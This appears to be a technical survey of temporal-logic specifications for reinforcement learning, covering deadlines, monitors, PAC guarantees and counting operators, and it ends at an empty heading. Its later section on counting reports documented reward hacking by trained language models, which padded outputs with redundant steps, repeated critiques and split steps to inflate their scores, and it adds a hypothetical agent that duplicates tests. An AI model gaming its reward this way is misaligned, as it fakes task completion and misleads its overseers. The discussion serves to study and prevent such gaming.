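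On a real-valued clock, the time left can take infinitely many values. *About Time* (Roy, Majumdar and colleagues, 2025) handles this by grouping together clock values that no timing condition in the task distinguishes. For one taxi task, the combined model has 51,000 states when time moves in whole steps, of which the learner visited only 1,050. With real-valued time it has 1,402,500 states, of which the learner visited only 3,148. With real-valued time, there may also be no best policy. In one of the paper's examples, the agent must wait before it acts, and shorter waits earn more reward. The reward approaches 11.3 as the wait shrinks towards zero, but a wait of exactly zero isn't allowed.

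### Runs that end and runs that do not

By step k, the automaton for F≤k delivered has reached Done or Missed. The designer can then end the run, give the agent a reward of 1 for Done or 0 for Missed, and start another run. No finite number of steps can settle whether a run satisfies G F delivered, so the designer has to reward repeated visits to accepting states, which brings back the difficulties with discounting.

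Bounded response falls in between, since its automaton can reach Missed but has no Done. Over an endless run, this can make the satisfaction probability useless as a goal. A robot with a 1% chance of missing each deadline gets through 100 requests without a miss 37% of the time, but like the robot that risks hitting a wall at every step, it is certain to fail eventually. Its satisfaction probability is therefore zero, the same as for a robot that misses half its deadlines. Cutting the run off at a fixed length makes the two robots comparable again. Bozkurt and colleagues, for example, use runs of at most 500 steps.

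### Learning to hit time windows

Wang and colleagues train simulated robots on tasks with time windows. Their automaton has one state for "waiting to visit a", one for "waiting to visit b" and a sink for failures. The moves it allows between states depend on a clock. The agent learns by deep Q-learning, in which a neural network estimates the value of each action.

In the first task, a robot on a 5×5 grid has to visit cell a between steps 5 and 10 and cell b between steps 15 and 20. One move in five slips sideways. The robot earns 100 for each visit within its window and nothing more after a failure. In a second version, each move also subtracts 5 from the reward. The robot learned to make both visits on time in both versions, and it took more direct paths in the second. The evidence is a reward curve and example paths, with no success rate.

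The second task uses a 10×10 grid with windows of 10–15 and 25–30. The task is a partially observable MDP (POMDP), meaning that the agent receives observations instead of the true state. It observes its correct cell nine times in ten and a neighbouring cell otherwise. The agent therefore uses its history of observations along with the automaton's state, which it always knows. It earns a reward of 100 only if it hits both windows, and it succeeded in about 90% of trials.

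The third task is set in an office divided into a 4×4 grid. The robot observes only whether each side has a wall, hallway, door or window, so some rooms look identical. It has to visit the printer room at step 5 or later, and then office a at step 10 or later. The paper shows a successful path but no success rate. The task sets an earliest step for each visit but no deadline, so its time limits do not prevent postponement.

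The formulas in the paper don't match these tasks. The first task's formula is G F[5,10] a and G F[15,20] b. Under the paper's definitions, "always" (G) opens a new window at every step, so the robot would have to visit a at least once in every six consecutive steps from step 5 onwards, and b just as often from step 15. With moves that slip one time in five, no policy could do this forever. The automaton also treats an early visit as a failure, while under F[5,10] an early visit has no effect. The experiments are therefore evidence that an agent can learn to visit two places within fixed windows, which is an easier problem than satisfying the formula.

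The method also uses a single clock for the whole run, which Wang and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation. Bounded response needs a clock that restarts when a request arrives. The formal definition of the combined state omits the clock, although the explanation includes it. Without the clock, the robot could not tell from its combined state whether a window was about to open or close.

A reward that comes only after the last deadline can also be hard to learn from. Roy and colleagues gave a simulated taxi three timed stages: pick up a passenger after at least 12 time units, reach a green zone within the next 15, and drop the passenger off within 15 more. An agent that earned 1 for completing all three and 0 otherwise did not learn the task reliably. An agent rewarded for each stage, under the same timing conditions, learned to complete all three.

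### Reward machines for signal temporal logic

A reward machine is an automaton with rewards attached to its states or moves. Two designs from 2026 combine reward machines with STL in different ways.

Bozkurt and colleagues translate the whole formula into an automaton that can split into copies, all of which must succeed. Each event that starts a new deadline creates a copy with its own clock. The agent sees a list of these copies as its queue of open deadlines. In the experiments, the list holds up to 50 entries, and when it is full, any further obligation counts as failed. One clock for the oldest open request would be enough to check whether the agent satisfies a bounded response formula, even in continuous time. The longer list lets the same method handle other formulas and treat a measurement close to a limit as only partly satisfying a condition.

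The paper tests the method in five simulated control tasks, including balancing a pole on a cart and moving robot arms. The agent has to move far to one side and then far to the other, without going too far. A harder version adds a deadline that requires the agent to return to the centre within 30 steps after each visit to either side. The comparison agents received either the last 5, 50 or 500 observations or a summary of past observations from a recurrent network. They performed much worse once the deadline applied, while the new method stayed at or near the best possible success rate. The difference in memory may not explain the whole gap, because the comparison agents also had a different reward, based on the robustness score.

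*On Tackling Complex Tasks with Reward Machines and Signal Temporal Logics* (Gómez Ruiz, Dang and Donzé, 2026) keeps the formulas separate from the reward machine. The designer draws a few stages by hand and uses short STL formulas as the events that move the agent from one stage to the next. This keeps the machine small and readable, but the designer has to choose the rewards, and a bad choice can reward the agent for waiting.

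In one version of the cart-and-pole task, the cart had to visit region A on the left and then stay in region B on the right. It earned 2 points per step after reaching A and 10 per step in B, and some agents stayed on the left collecting 2 points per step. The designers added a formula that ends the run if, starting at some step between 100 and 200, the cart stays left of centre for 300 steps. A cart that is still on the left at step 100 and never leaves therefore stops earning points at step 400. With this rule, all ten training runs reached a total reward of about 3,000, while some of the ten runs without it levelled off at around 800.

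In another test, an agent had to fetch a key and open a door on a 12×12 grid. It averaged a reward of 0.979 with the reward machine and 0.197 without it. Both formulas for this task include a time limit, but the machine also tracks whether the agent has the key, so the improvement is not clear evidence that the deadline helped.

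## What changes when failure can be seen in finite time

An observer can tell from a finite log that the robot has broken F≤10 delivered, but not that it has broken F delivered. Because of this difference, the robot can break an obligation that has a deadline, an observer can catch the violation, and a learning agent can have a guarantee after a finite amount of practice. That guarantee needs more than a deadline on each delivery.

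### A duty with no date

Deontic logic is the logic of obligations and permissions. Hindriks and van Riemsdijk (2013), in *A Real-Time Semantics for Norms with Deadlines*, discuss a rule that a seller must hand over a receipt if a buyer pays. The rule gives no date, so whenever the buyer complains, the seller can answer that the receipt will come later. Broersen, in *Strategic Deontic Temporal Logic as a Reduction to ATL*, makes the same argument about a smoker who has a duty to stop some day. Applied to the seller, it runs as follows:

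1. Nothing counts as an obligation unless someone could violate it.
2. To violate it, a person must at some moment have already failed.
3. At every moment after the sale, the seller can still hand over the receipt later.
4. So there is no moment at which she has already failed.
5. The rule therefore puts her under no obligation.

Broersen thinks most deontic logicians would accept the first premise. The second is easier to dispute, because an endless trace with no receipt violates "eventually a receipt", even though the violation happens at no particular moment. Broersen allows for something like this by separating the duties an agent reasons about from the requirements a designer places on it. A design can violate an undated requirement, and a designer may be able to prove that it does. But this doesn't help an agent decide what to do today, because waiting one more day never puts it in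 breach.

Ordinary duties have implied dates, and nobody thinks the seller may take thirty years. This supports the argument, since the rule would not bind her if people did not read a date into it. An agent that optimises a formula does not infer a date, so the designer has to write it down.

A deadline can be an event, such as the buyer leaving the shop, instead of a clock time. Broersen's example is the Dutch traffic rule that drivers must signal before they turn. But a driver who never turns never has to signal, and a seller who can keep the buyer in the shop can keep postponing the receipt. Broersen therefore counts an event as a real deadline only if the agent cannot prevent it.

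A stronger objection is that people can permanently fail a duty that has no deadline. Broersen mentions someone who has to return a library book some day but burns it, and someone who has to shake the president's hand some day but cuts off his own hands. A finite record can establish these failures if the reader also knows that such acts make the duties impossible to fulfil.

Broersen accepts that an agent commits a violation by making a task impossible, but replies that not every duty can be violated this way, because a smoker cannot destroy the possibility of stopping. He also finds it contrived to read "return the book some day" as only "don't destroy it". He suggests treating such cases as breaches of a further duty to keep the task possible. That further duty doesn't prevent indefinite postponement, because a robot waiting at its dock keeps the delivery possible at every step.

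Death also ends the seller's chance to comply, so it works as a deadline of sorts. It is a poor one, because she doesn't know when it will come and nobody can hold her to the duty afterwards. A program that runs indefinitely has no such deadline.

### The day after a missed deadline

Hindriks and van Riemsdijk write a norm as a trigger, a goal and a time limit. For example, "paid, receipt, one day" means that a seller must provide a receipt within one day of being paid. A seller who takes longer has violated the norm, but the deadline alone does not determine what she owes after it passes.

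The duty to finish a task may lapse once the deadline is missed. Hindriks and van Riemsdijk give the example of a wedding cake, which nobody needs after the wedding. The baker has no reason to continue the next day, and he may stop sooner if he can see that he will be late. A robot with a pass/fail reward for F≤10 delivered is in the same position if it has not delivered by step 10, because it then gets no reward whether it delivers or returns to its dock.

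The duty may instead persist, as a debt does. But the remaining duty has no deadline, so the seller can keep postponing it without committing a second violation. Suppose producing the receipt takes effort she values at 2. If the penalty for missing the deadline is a single charge of 50, she owes it whether or not she later produces the receipt, so she saves 2 by never producing it. If the penalty is 1 for every day she is late, she does best to hand the receipt over at once, because each day of waiting adds to what she owes.

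A penalty may also replace the duty. In *Tackling Temporal Deontic Challenges with Equilibrium Logic*, Soldà, Cabalar and colleagues (2025) describe a rule under which anyone who breaks quarantine must pay a fine by the end of the month, though in their example the quarantine continues as well. If the fine replaced the duty, the offender would have a reason to pay the next day but no reason to do the original task. The duty would also be weaker beforehand, because a seller facing a fine of 1 would pay it rather than spend 2 on the receipt. The fine needs its own due date, or the seller could put off paying it forever.

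Broersen makes the penalty part of the obligation. At one extreme, the penalty is impossible, so the agent cannot reach the deadline without having done the task, and the obligation becomes a hard constraint. At the other, the penalty happens whether or not the agent meets the deadline, so the obligation has no force.

The designer also has to decide what happens when the trigger recurs. Hindriks and van Riemsdijk consider a rule that people must leave a building within ten minutes of an alarm. If the alarm keeps ringing, the deadline should stay the same. But if someone announces that everyone has ten minutes to leave, and repeats the announcement two minutes later, the deadline arguably becomes two minutes later. If someone repeated the announcement every two minutes forever, the deadline would never arrive. The bounded response formula avoids this problem because a new request does not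 extend the deadline of an earlier one.

### What a monitor can report

F delivered is a liveness property in Alpern and Schneider's sense, since any finite log can still continue in a way that satisfies it. Every violation of a safety property shows up in a finite log, after which no continuation can satisfy the property. "Never hit a wall" is a safety property, because the log up to the first collision proves the violation. Henzinger, Mazzocchi and Sarac (2023) explain in *Quantitative safety and liveness* that the classification depends on whether a finite beginning of a trace can falsify a property.

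Bounded response, G(request → F≤k delivered), is also a safety property. If a trace violates it, a request arrives at some step i and no delivery occurs from step i through step i + k. The log records the whole violation by step i + k, and no later event can change it. The same reasoning fails for G(request → F delivered), because a violation is then a request that is never followed by a delivery, and no finite log covers every later step.

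| Formula | Can a finite log prove success? | Can a finite log prove failure? |
|---|---|---|
| F delivered | Yes | No |
| G(request → F delivered) | No | No |
| G(not at a wall) | No | Yes |
| G(request → F≤10 delivered) | No | Yes |
| F≤10 delivered | Yes | Yes |

A monitor for bounded response can run the formula's automaton and raise an alarm when the automaton enters the state Missed. If the log is accurate, the monitor gives no false alarms and detects every violation. It can never confirm that the robot has succeeded, because the robot might not answer the next request in time.

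The monitor also raises the alarm only after the deadline has passed. To warn earlier, it needs a model of the building as well as the log. It could then raise the alarm when, for example, the robot is four moves away with three steps left.

With a real-valued clock, this reasoning also requires that time eventually reach the deadline. A trace can contain infinitely many events without getting there if they occur at 5 seconds, 7.5 seconds, 8.75 seconds and so on, each halving the time left before a ten-second deadline. Henzinger's *Sooner Is Safer Than Later* (1992) defines safety and liveness for real-time properties relative to the progress of time. Hindriks and van Riemsdijk exclude such traces by requiring the clock to pass every value eventually.

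### Learning with a guarantee

A learning agent doesn't know the transition probabilities of its environment, so it has to estimate them from observed transitions, called samples. The usual guarantee is called "probably approximately correct", or PAC. The designer chooses a tolerance ε and a failure probability δ, and the algorithm must return, with probability at least 1 − δ, a policy whose satisfaction probability is within ε of the best possible. The number of samples may depend on ε, δ, the formula and the numbers of states and actions, but not on the transition probabilities, since the agent doesn't know them.

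Yang, Littman and Carbin (2021), in *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives*, prove that an algorithm with this guarantee in every environment exists for an LTL formula if and only if the formula is "finitary". A formula is finitary if, for some fixed horizon H, the first H steps of any trace determine whether the trace satisfies it.

F≤10 delivered is finitary because steps 0 to 10 determine whether it holds. F delivered and "never hit a wall" are not finitary. Neither is bounded response, because its outer "always" has no end. A deadline for each delivery therefore lets a monitor detect the robot's failures but does not provide the PAC guarantee. To get that guarantee, the designer also has to limit the period the formula covers, for example by requiring an answer within 10 steps to every request made in the first 1,000 steps.

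### Two buildings that look the same

Yang and colleagues prove the negative half of the theorem with two environments that an agent cannot easily tell apart. In a version for the delivery robot, the dock has a red door and a blue door. Both usually jam, and each attempt to open one succeeds with probability p. In the first building, the red door leads to the addressee and the blue door leads to a lift shaft with no way out. In the second building, the destinations are swapped. The specification is F delivered, and a robot that always tries the correct door satisfies it with probability one.

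Under any policy, the robot's success probabilities in the two buildings add up to 1, because each door leads to success in one building and failure in the other. So if ε is below one half, no policy can be within ε of the best in both.

Until a door opens, the robot's experience is the same in both buildings. Whatever method it uses to choose a policy from that experience, in at least one building it has at least an even chance of choosing badly. The probability that neither door opens in N attempts is (1 − p)^N, so in that building the overall probability of a bad choice is at least ½(1 − p)^N. To keep this at or below δ, the robot needs

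N ≥ log(2δ) / log(1 − p).

With δ = 0.1, that means at least 16 attempts if p is 0.1, 1,609 if p is 0.001 and about 1.6 million if p is 0.000001. Since the robot doesn't know p, no number of attempts chosen in advance is always enough.

Yang and colleagues extend the argument to every formula that is not finitary. For each one, they find a pattern of labels that a trace can repeat any number of times without settling the outcome. Repeating the pattern forever gives one verdict, and leaving it in a certain way gives the other. They use this pattern for the dock, with its endless repetition behind one door and the departure from it behind the other. In *A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning*, Alur, Bansal and colleagues (2021) independently proved that no PAC algorithm works for all safety specifications or for all "reach the goal" specifications. Their result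 leaves open whether some individual formulas in those classes are learnable, a question that the theorem of Yang and colleagues settles.

### Why a horizon helps, and what it costs

Now suppose the robot has only 100 attempts to get through the correct door, and p is 0.000001. The best policy succeeds with probability

1 − (1 − 0.000001)^100 ≈ 0.0001,

or about once in 10,000 runs. A robot that always tries the wrong door never succeeds, so choosing wrongly costs only 0.0001. If ε is 0.01, every policy is close enough to the best, and the robot doesn't need to learn which door is which.

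With 100 attempts and ε = 0.01, a wrong choice of door exceeds the tolerance only if p is above about 0.0001. In that case, about 16,000 practice attempts are enough to reduce the probability of a wrong choice to 0.1. The robot can therefore stop after 16,000 practice attempts without knowing p. In this example, the number of practice attempts it needs grows roughly in proportion to H/ε.

*A PAC Learning Algorithm for LTL and Omega-Regular Objectives in MDPs* (Perez, Somenzi and Trivedi, 2023) explains that a small change in the transition probabilities causes only a small change in a policy's value over a fixed horizon, but can change the value completely over an endless run. For example, a robot that never hits a wall satisfies "never hit a wall" with probability 1. A robot with a one-in-a-million chance of hitting a wall at each step satisfies it with probability 0 over an endless run,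 but with probability about 0.9999 over 100 steps.

To prove the positive half of their theorem, Yang and colleagues convert a finitary formula into a reward over H steps and apply an existing algorithm with a PAC guarantee. The upper bound on the number of samples has one term that grows with H³/ε² and another that grows with H⁴/ε. Doubling H multiplies these terms by 8 and 16, not counting the effect of any extra automaton states.

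A later paper by the same three researchers, *Computably Continuous Reinforcement-Learning Objectives are PAC-learnable* (2023), covers objectives that give a trace a score instead of a pass or fail. These objectives are PAC-learnable if, for any tolerance, some finite number of steps determines the score to within that tolerance. Discounted rewards meet this condition, so discounting is another way to get a guarantee.

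The guarantee is easy to meet when even the best policy almost always fails. In the example with 100 attempts, an algorithm could return a policy that always tries the door to the lift shaft and still meet the guarantee. To guarantee a success rate within 10% of the best policy's, the designer would have to set ε to 0.00001, which raises the number of practice attempts to about 16 million.

Without the deadline, a robot that knew the correct door would be certain to deliver eventually, taking a million attempts on average. The deadline replaces that task with one that almost every run fails, and the original task remains unlearnable. For the best policy to have a 90% chance of success, the deadline would have to allow about 2.3 million attempts, and the bound on the samples needed would rise accordingly. A designer therefore needs to know the learned policy's actual success rate as well as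 how close it is to the best policy's rate.

### Experiments and weaker guarantees

Yang and colleagues also tested 15 learning algorithms, combining five ways of turning a formula into rewards with three standard learning methods. In one test, they used the two-door problem without a deadline, varying p from 0.1 to 0.001 and the number of samples from 10 to 100,000. For each setting, they estimated how often an algorithm learned a policy within 0.1 of the best.

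In their most detailed results, this success rate rose from 0 towards 1 as the number of samples increased, but the rise came later when p was smaller. They describe the number of samples needed for a 90% success rate as growing exponentially as p falls, while their lower bound requires only that it grow roughly in proportion to 1/p. The other algorithms gave similar results, as did a second test on a grid where the agent often fails to move and some cells trap it forever.

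These experiments show that existing algorithms depend on a probability that the designer usually doesn't know. They don't test the positive half of the theorem, because in both tasks the agent must reach a goal eventually, with no deadline.

A designer can keep a formula without a deadline and still get a guarantee by knowing more about the environment. Perez and colleagues' algorithm needs a "recurrence time", which measures how long a run takes to reveal its long-term behaviour. If the designer doesn't know this time, the smallest nonzero transition probability gives an upper bound on it, but that bound can be very large. For three states and ε = 0.1, it is about 18,000 steps if the smallest probability is 0.1, and about 18 million if it is 0.01.

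The algorithm in *Reinforcement Learning for Reachability* (Palasamudram, Svoboda and colleagues, 2026) does without this knowledge by guessing. At stage k, it assumes that the smallest transition probability is at least 1/2^k, and it sets both ε and δ to 1/2^k. The guess eventually becomes low enough to be correct, and ε eventually becomes smaller than the gap between the best policy and the next best. Because the failure probabilities add up to a finite number, the algorithm makes only finitely many mistakes, with probability one, and so produces only optimal policies from some stage on.

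The algorithm cannot detect when it has reached that stage, so no finite amount of bad performance would contradict its guarantee. The seller's promise of a receipt has the same weakness. In practice, the algorithm did well early. Across nine benchmark problems, the learned policy's success rate settled at a median of stage 2. On one of them, the algorithm's upper and lower bounds on the best success rate began to converge only around stage 16, long after it had found an optimal policy.

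## Counting obligations: at least n items

One delivery by step 10 satisfies `F≤10 delivered`, no matter how many parcels are waiting, so a designer who wants five parcels delivered has to write that number into the specification.

### Writing "at least n times"

Ordinary temporal logic can count by nesting. The formula for two deliveries is

F(delivered ∧ X F delivered),

where X means "at the next step". In words, at some step the robot delivers, and from the step after that a delivery is still to come. The X is essential. "Eventually" includes the present, so in F(delivered ∧ F delivered) a single delivery satisfies both parts. Each further delivery adds another layer.

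*Counting CTL* (Meyer, 2010) gives the example of a cash machine that must refuse to pay out after three mistakes. Writing this rule takes four nested "eventually" operators, or one with the condition "#error ≥ 3". For the parcels, the counting operator C≥n[a,b] delivered holds at step i if the robot delivers at n or more of the steps from i + a to i + b. The requirement of at least five deliveries by step 100 is then written C≥5[0,100] delivered.

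*Counting LTL* (Laroussinie, Meyer and Petonnet, 2010) proves that counting conditions of this kind do not let LTL express anything new, but they can make formulas far shorter. Take the requirement that the robot at some time makes k deliveries without recharging in between. Any LTL formula for it needs at least k − 1 nested operators. For a thousand deliveries, that is at least 999 nested operators, whereas the counting version can just use the number 1000. However, deciding whether any trace satisfies a counting formula can take exponential space, while polynomial space is enough for LTL.

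Nesting operators with deadlines is an error-prone way to require two deliveries within ten steps. In F≤10(delivered ∧ X F≤9 delivered), the inner deadline starts only when the first delivery happens, so a robot that delivers at steps 10 and 20 satisfies the formula. A correct nested formula has to list every step at which the first delivery could happen, each with its own remaining time for the second. The counting operator avoids this list because it uses one interval for all the deliveries.

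### Counting on a real-valued clock

That list is finite only because time comes in whole steps. If the first delivery can come at any real-valued time, there are infinitely many cases. Amir Pnueli conjectured that the usual real-time logics, such as MITL, cannot express "X and then Y will both happen within the next unit of time". In *Expressiveness of Metric modalities for continuous time*, Hirshfeld and Rabinovich (2007) proved the conjecture and showed that these logics cannot express "at least two X within the next unit" either.

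Hirshfeld and Rabinovich's proof uses a very regular trace. Suppose the robot delivers every 40 seconds, and the logic can express "within the next minute" but cannot count. They show that the truth of any formula in this logic eventually settles into one of four patterns: always true, always false, true exactly at the deliveries, or true exactly between them. "At least two deliveries in the next minute" fits none of these because its truth value changes between deliveries. It is false 10 seconds after a delivery, when the next two are 30 and 70 seconds away, and true 30 seconds after a delivery, when they are 10 and 50 seconds away.

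Adding an operator for "at least two" does not make it possible to express "at least three", and the same holds for each higher count. Over the full real line, no finite set of operators from a broad class can express all the counts. Counting operators are still needed when exact times are allowed. *On the Expressiveness and Monitoring of Metric Temporal Logic* (2018) recounts that, in continuous time, they are exactly what MTL lacks compared with first-order logic that can refer to "one unit later".

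*Metric Temporal Logic with Counting* (Madnani, Krishna and Pandya, 2015) adds two operators to MTL. One counts events in an interval, as in "between 90 and 120 heartbeats in the third minute of exercise". The other counts events until some condition holds, as in "pedal slowly until the bicycle has covered a kilometre, which must take one to two minutes". Over finite traces in which formulas are evaluated only at events, each operator can express properties that the other cannot. With both operators added, it is still decidable whether any trace satisfies a given formula.

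When an interval starts later than the present, people can also confuse "three deliveries between minutes 2 and 3" with "the third delivery comes between minutes 2 and 3". *When Do You Start Counting?* (Ho and Madnani, 2024) shows the difference with a trace that has events at 0.5, 1.5 and 2.5. Only the third event falls inside the interval, so the trace satisfies the second requirement but not the first. The paper also shows that a previously proposed translation from later intervals to ones that start now is wrong, and gives a more complicated one that works.

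A counting operator is a convenience when a robot's time advances in discrete steps, but it can be the only way to state the task when the robot has a real-valued clock.

### Four specifications for the same parcels

The table assumes that the robot can make at most one delivery per step.

| Requirement | Formula | What the robot can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Five deliveries, no date | C≥5[0,∞) delivered | Make four and put off the fifth forever, with no finite log to prove a violation |
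| One delivery by step 100 | F≤100 delivered | Take one envelope to the nearest desk and leave the rest |
| Five deliveries by step 100 | C≥5[0,100] delivered | Make all five at steps 96 to 100, then stop |
| Five deliveries in every 100 steps | G C≥5[0,99] delivered | Deliver in bursts of five, with 95 idle steps after each |

A minimum count does not prevent indefinite postponement unless it has a deadline. If a robot must make at least five deliveries and has made four, the remaining obligation is F delivered (eventually deliver), so waiting at its dock and going to deliver are again tied. A deadline alone prevents postponement of only the first delivery, and the robot can meet it with a token act.

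Requiring five deliveries by step 100 closes both gaps. This requirement is also finitary, so a monitor can confirm both success and failure, and a learning algorithm can have the PAC guarantee. Failure can become certain before the deadline, for example if the robot has made no deliveries by the end of step 96 and has only four steps left for five parcels. A sixth delivery doesn't affect whether the formula is satisfied, so an agent with a pass/fail reward has no reason to make one.

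The last requirement suits a service that never ends. Like bounded response, it is a safety property.

### Fixed and sliding windows

"Five deliveries in every 100 steps" has two readings. With fixed windows, the designer divides time into blocks (steps 0 to 99, 100 to 199 and so on), and each block must contain at least five deliveries. With sliding windows, every run of 100 consecutive steps must contain at least five, wherever it starts. The formula in the table uses sliding windows.

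Suppose the robot makes a burst of deliveries at the end of one block and another at the start of the next, then repeats the pattern:

| Fixed window | Steps with a delivery | Number |
|---|---|---|
| 0–99 | 95–99 | 5 |
| 100–199 | 100–104 | 5 |
| 200–299 | 295–299 | 5 |
| 300–399 | 300–304 | 5 |

Every block has the required five deliveries, yet the robot does nothing for 190 steps, from step 105 to step 294. A sliding-window monitor would raise an alarm at step 200, because steps 101 to 200 contain only four deliveries.

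If a robot must make n deliveries every w steps, sliding windows limit an idle gap to w − n steps, because any window that covers the gap must also have room for n deliveries. Fixed windows allow a gap of up to 2(w − n) steps, because the robot can finish early in one block and start late in the next.

European labour law has the same ambiguity. In the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Maio Marques da Rosa* (2017), a Portuguese casino worker argued that a right to a rest period "per each seven-day period" meant rest after six working days at the latest. The court rejected this sliding reading, with w = 7 and n = 1, and held that the rest could fall anywhere in each seven-day period. An employer can then give a rest day at the start of one period and the end of the next, with 12 working days between them, as the payroll institute CIPP's *Working 12 consecutive days without a weekly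 rest break is permissible* (2017) explains. The Portuguese court had also asked about a schedule with two rest days a week, in which a worker has Monday and Tuesday off, works ten days, and then has Saturday and Sunday off. The gaps of 12 and 10 working days both equal 2(w − n), with n = 1 and n = 2 respectively.

Two years later the same court was stricter about a maximum. French rules capped police working time at an average of 48 hours a week over each calendar half-year. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment in Case C-254/18* (2019) allowed fixed periods only if national law also ensured that the average held over every six-month period straddling two of them. Otherwise, an employer could schedule a very long stretch of work across the boundary. A designer's choice between fixed and rolling periods likewise depends on how much harm a long gap or a dense burst would do.

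Engineers who schedule computing tasks use sliding windows over requests instead of steps. Under an "(m, k)-firm" constraint, at least m of any k consecutive requests must meet their deadlines. Goossens (2008), in *(m,k)-firm constraints and DBP scheduling*, attributes this constraint to Hamdaoui and colleagues. A period with no requests does not violate it, so it may suit the delivery robot better than a quota the robot cannot fill when nobody has sent a parcel.

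### How large the counter gets

The automaton for "n deliveries by step k" adds a count of deliveries to the countdown for a single deadline. For two deliveries by step 3, it looks like this:

| State | Delivery at this step | No delivery at this step |
|---|---|---|
| None made, 3 left (start) | One made, 2 left | None made, 2 left |
| None made, 2 left | One made, 1 left | None made, 1 left |
| None made, 1 left | One made, 0 left | Missed |
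| One made, 2 left | Done | One made, 1 left |
| One made, 1 left | Done | One made, 0 left |
| One made, 0 left | Done | Missed |

With Done and Missed, that makes eight states. In general, an automaton for at least n items by step k has n(k + 2 − n) + 2 states, because each count below n has k + 2 − n values of the time left at which success is still possible. Requiring five deliveries by step 100 therefore takes 487 states.

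Fixed windows need about the same number of states, because the automaton can reset its count at the start of each block. Sliding windows need many more, because each delivery drops out of the window at its own time, so the automaton has to track when each of the last n happened. There are w!/(n!(w − n)!) ways to place n deliveries among w steps. For five in every 100 steps, that is 75,287,520 states, plus Missed.

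Published figures match this formula. The software package WeaklyHard builds a three-state automaton for "at least one success in any three". In *Over-approximation of weakly-hard constraints for control systems verification (Extended)*, de Maeyer, Hermanns and Maggio (2026) report about 45,000 states for "at most two missed deadlines in any 300", where the formula gives 44,850. They replace this automaton with a smaller one that also accepts some forbidden sequences. If a control system is safe under every sequence the smaller automaton accepts, it is safe under the real constraint. But if the smaller automaton were used to assign rewards, it could reward an agent for some violations.

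A designer who can accept a stricter rule can use fewer states. "At least one delivery in every 20 steps" needs 20 states plus Missed. It implies at least five deliveries in every 100 steps, because any 100 consecutive steps divide into five runs of 20. However, the robot can no longer meet the requirement by delivering in bursts.

*Counting Reward Automata*, by Bester, Rosman and colleagues (2023), keeps the count in a separate variable instead of using a state for each value. In one of its tasks, an agent must visit a cell marked A some number of times, then B, then C as many times as it visited A. Two working states and one counter can handle any number of visits to A, which no ordinary reward machine can do. As with a clock variable, the learner still has to see the counter's value, so the combined state space grows with the number of values the counter can take.

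### The same parcel five times

The operator counts the steps at which the label "delivered" holds, so the count depends on how that label is defined. If a sensor sets the label whenever a parcel is lying on the right desk, the count reaches five when a robot delivers one parcel and then stands still for four more steps.

The specification can fix this by giving each parcel its own label. If five particular parcels are required, the designer writes F≤100 delivered₁ ∧ … ∧ F≤100 delivered₅, and delivering the same parcel again no longer helps satisfy the formula. If any five of twenty parcels will do, the automaton has to track which ones have arrived. There are 6,196 possible sets of fewer than five parcels, and the automaton needs a separate countdown for each.

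Distinct labels do not define what makes two items different. A robot that can print barcodes can put five different ones on a single parcel, so that it counts as five items. The problem is worse with text, because two differently worded sentences may make the same point.

The parcel examples are invented, as is the similar case of a coding agent that is asked for twenty tests and submits twenty copies of one test. The closest documented cases come from language models in training. In *Chart-RVR*, Sinha, Frunza and colleagues (2025) trained models with three billion parameters to answer questions about charts. One part of the reward was 1 if the response's length was between a minimum and a maximum, and 0 otherwise. They report that some responses reached the minimum with identical, redundant steps, and they describe a fix that gives no reward for filler. The minimum in this case applied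 to length, not to the number of items.

*Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) describes a similar problem in a task with no minimum count. The researchers trained a model to write critiques like those of human reviewers. When they rewarded it for recall, the share of the human critiques that its own critiques covered, it wrote far too many. A reward that also penalised irrelevant critiques worked for longer, but late in training the model began to repeat the same critique. Its reward for critiques rose while its reward for correct final judgements fell. The researchers then instructed the system that compared critiques to check for repeated arguments first. This check is an informal version of distinct labels, and its reliability depends on how well the system recognises when two arguments are the same.

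*Linking Process to Outcome* (2025) instead ties each reasoning step's reward to the final outcome. This prevented a problem seen under two common ways of rewarding each step, where the reward climbed quickly while the text became repetitive and accuracy fell. For the robot, the same approach would mean counting a delivery only if the addressee ends up with what they needed, which the designer may not be able to measure.

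### One parcel cut into five

A robot can also open a box of five folders and deliver them one by one. The folders are different objects, so distinct labels do not help.

The usual fix is a minimum size, such as counting only parcels of at least one kilogram. The robot can still split a five-kilogram box into five one-kilogram parcels, and a letter containing a passport no longer counts. The designer can instead give items different weights. The counting logics of Laroussinie and colleagues allow conditions such as 3 × #large + #small ≥ 15. If the weights match the contents, splitting a box doesn't increase the total, but one very heavy consignment could then fill the quota and leave four people without their parcels.

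*ScalePRM* documents splitting in a trained model. Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues (2025) trained a mathematics model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, on solutions that a second model judged. The reward was 0.4 times the share of steps the judge marked correct, plus 0.6 if it marked the whole solution correct. A failed solution with four correct steps and one wrong one receives 0.4 × 4/5 = 0.32. If the model splits each correct step into five, it receives 0.4 × 20/21 = 0.38 for the same mathematics. During training, the model started to break simple operations into excessive sub-steps, and the average number of steps rose. The task had no minimum count, so this shows only that a model can learn to split items when splitting raises its reward.

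Whether a model adds steps or combines them depends on how the reward is calculated. In *Stop Summation* (2025), adding up the rewards for all steps led a model to produce more "thinking" steps and fewer attempts at a solution. When the calculation penalised solutions with many steps, the model learned to put everything into one very large step. The paper proposes scoring a solution by its worst step instead, so that extra easy steps cannot raise the score. A task that needs five items still has to specify that count.

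### Taken back and delivered again

The robot can also hand over a parcel, take it back and hand it over again. Five handovers count as five deliveries, but the addressee ends up with at most one parcel.

The fix here is to require a net count, so that deliveries minus removals is at least five. In general, allowing subtraction makes counting LTL undecidable, just as single-point intervals do for MTL in continuous time. For computation tree logic (CTL), *Counting CTL* (Laroussinie, Meyer and Petonnet, 2012) shows that a program can check in polynomial time whether a system meets single conditions of this kind, such as "never more messages received than sent", which plain CTL cannot express. Checking becomes undecidable only when such conditions are combined within one operator.

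A deadline removes this problem, because by step 100 the net count can take only finitely many values and an ordinary automaton can track it. But the automaton can no longer accept a run as soon as the count reaches five. It has to wait until step 100 to check the count, because the robot could deliver five parcels by step 60 and collect them again by step 70.

Even then, five deliveries of parcel 1 and no removals would pass if the sensor miscounted repeats. The designer can prevent both tricks by counting results instead of events, requiring that at least five different parcels be with their addressees at step 100. This still allows the robot to take the parcels back at step 101, unless the designer also requires that they stay where they are and says for how long.

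## Choosing the deadline and the count

Deadlines and minimum counts prevent idleness only if the designer picks sensible numbers. If a number is far too demanding, the robot may stay at its dock, just as it may without a deadline.

### Too tight and too loose

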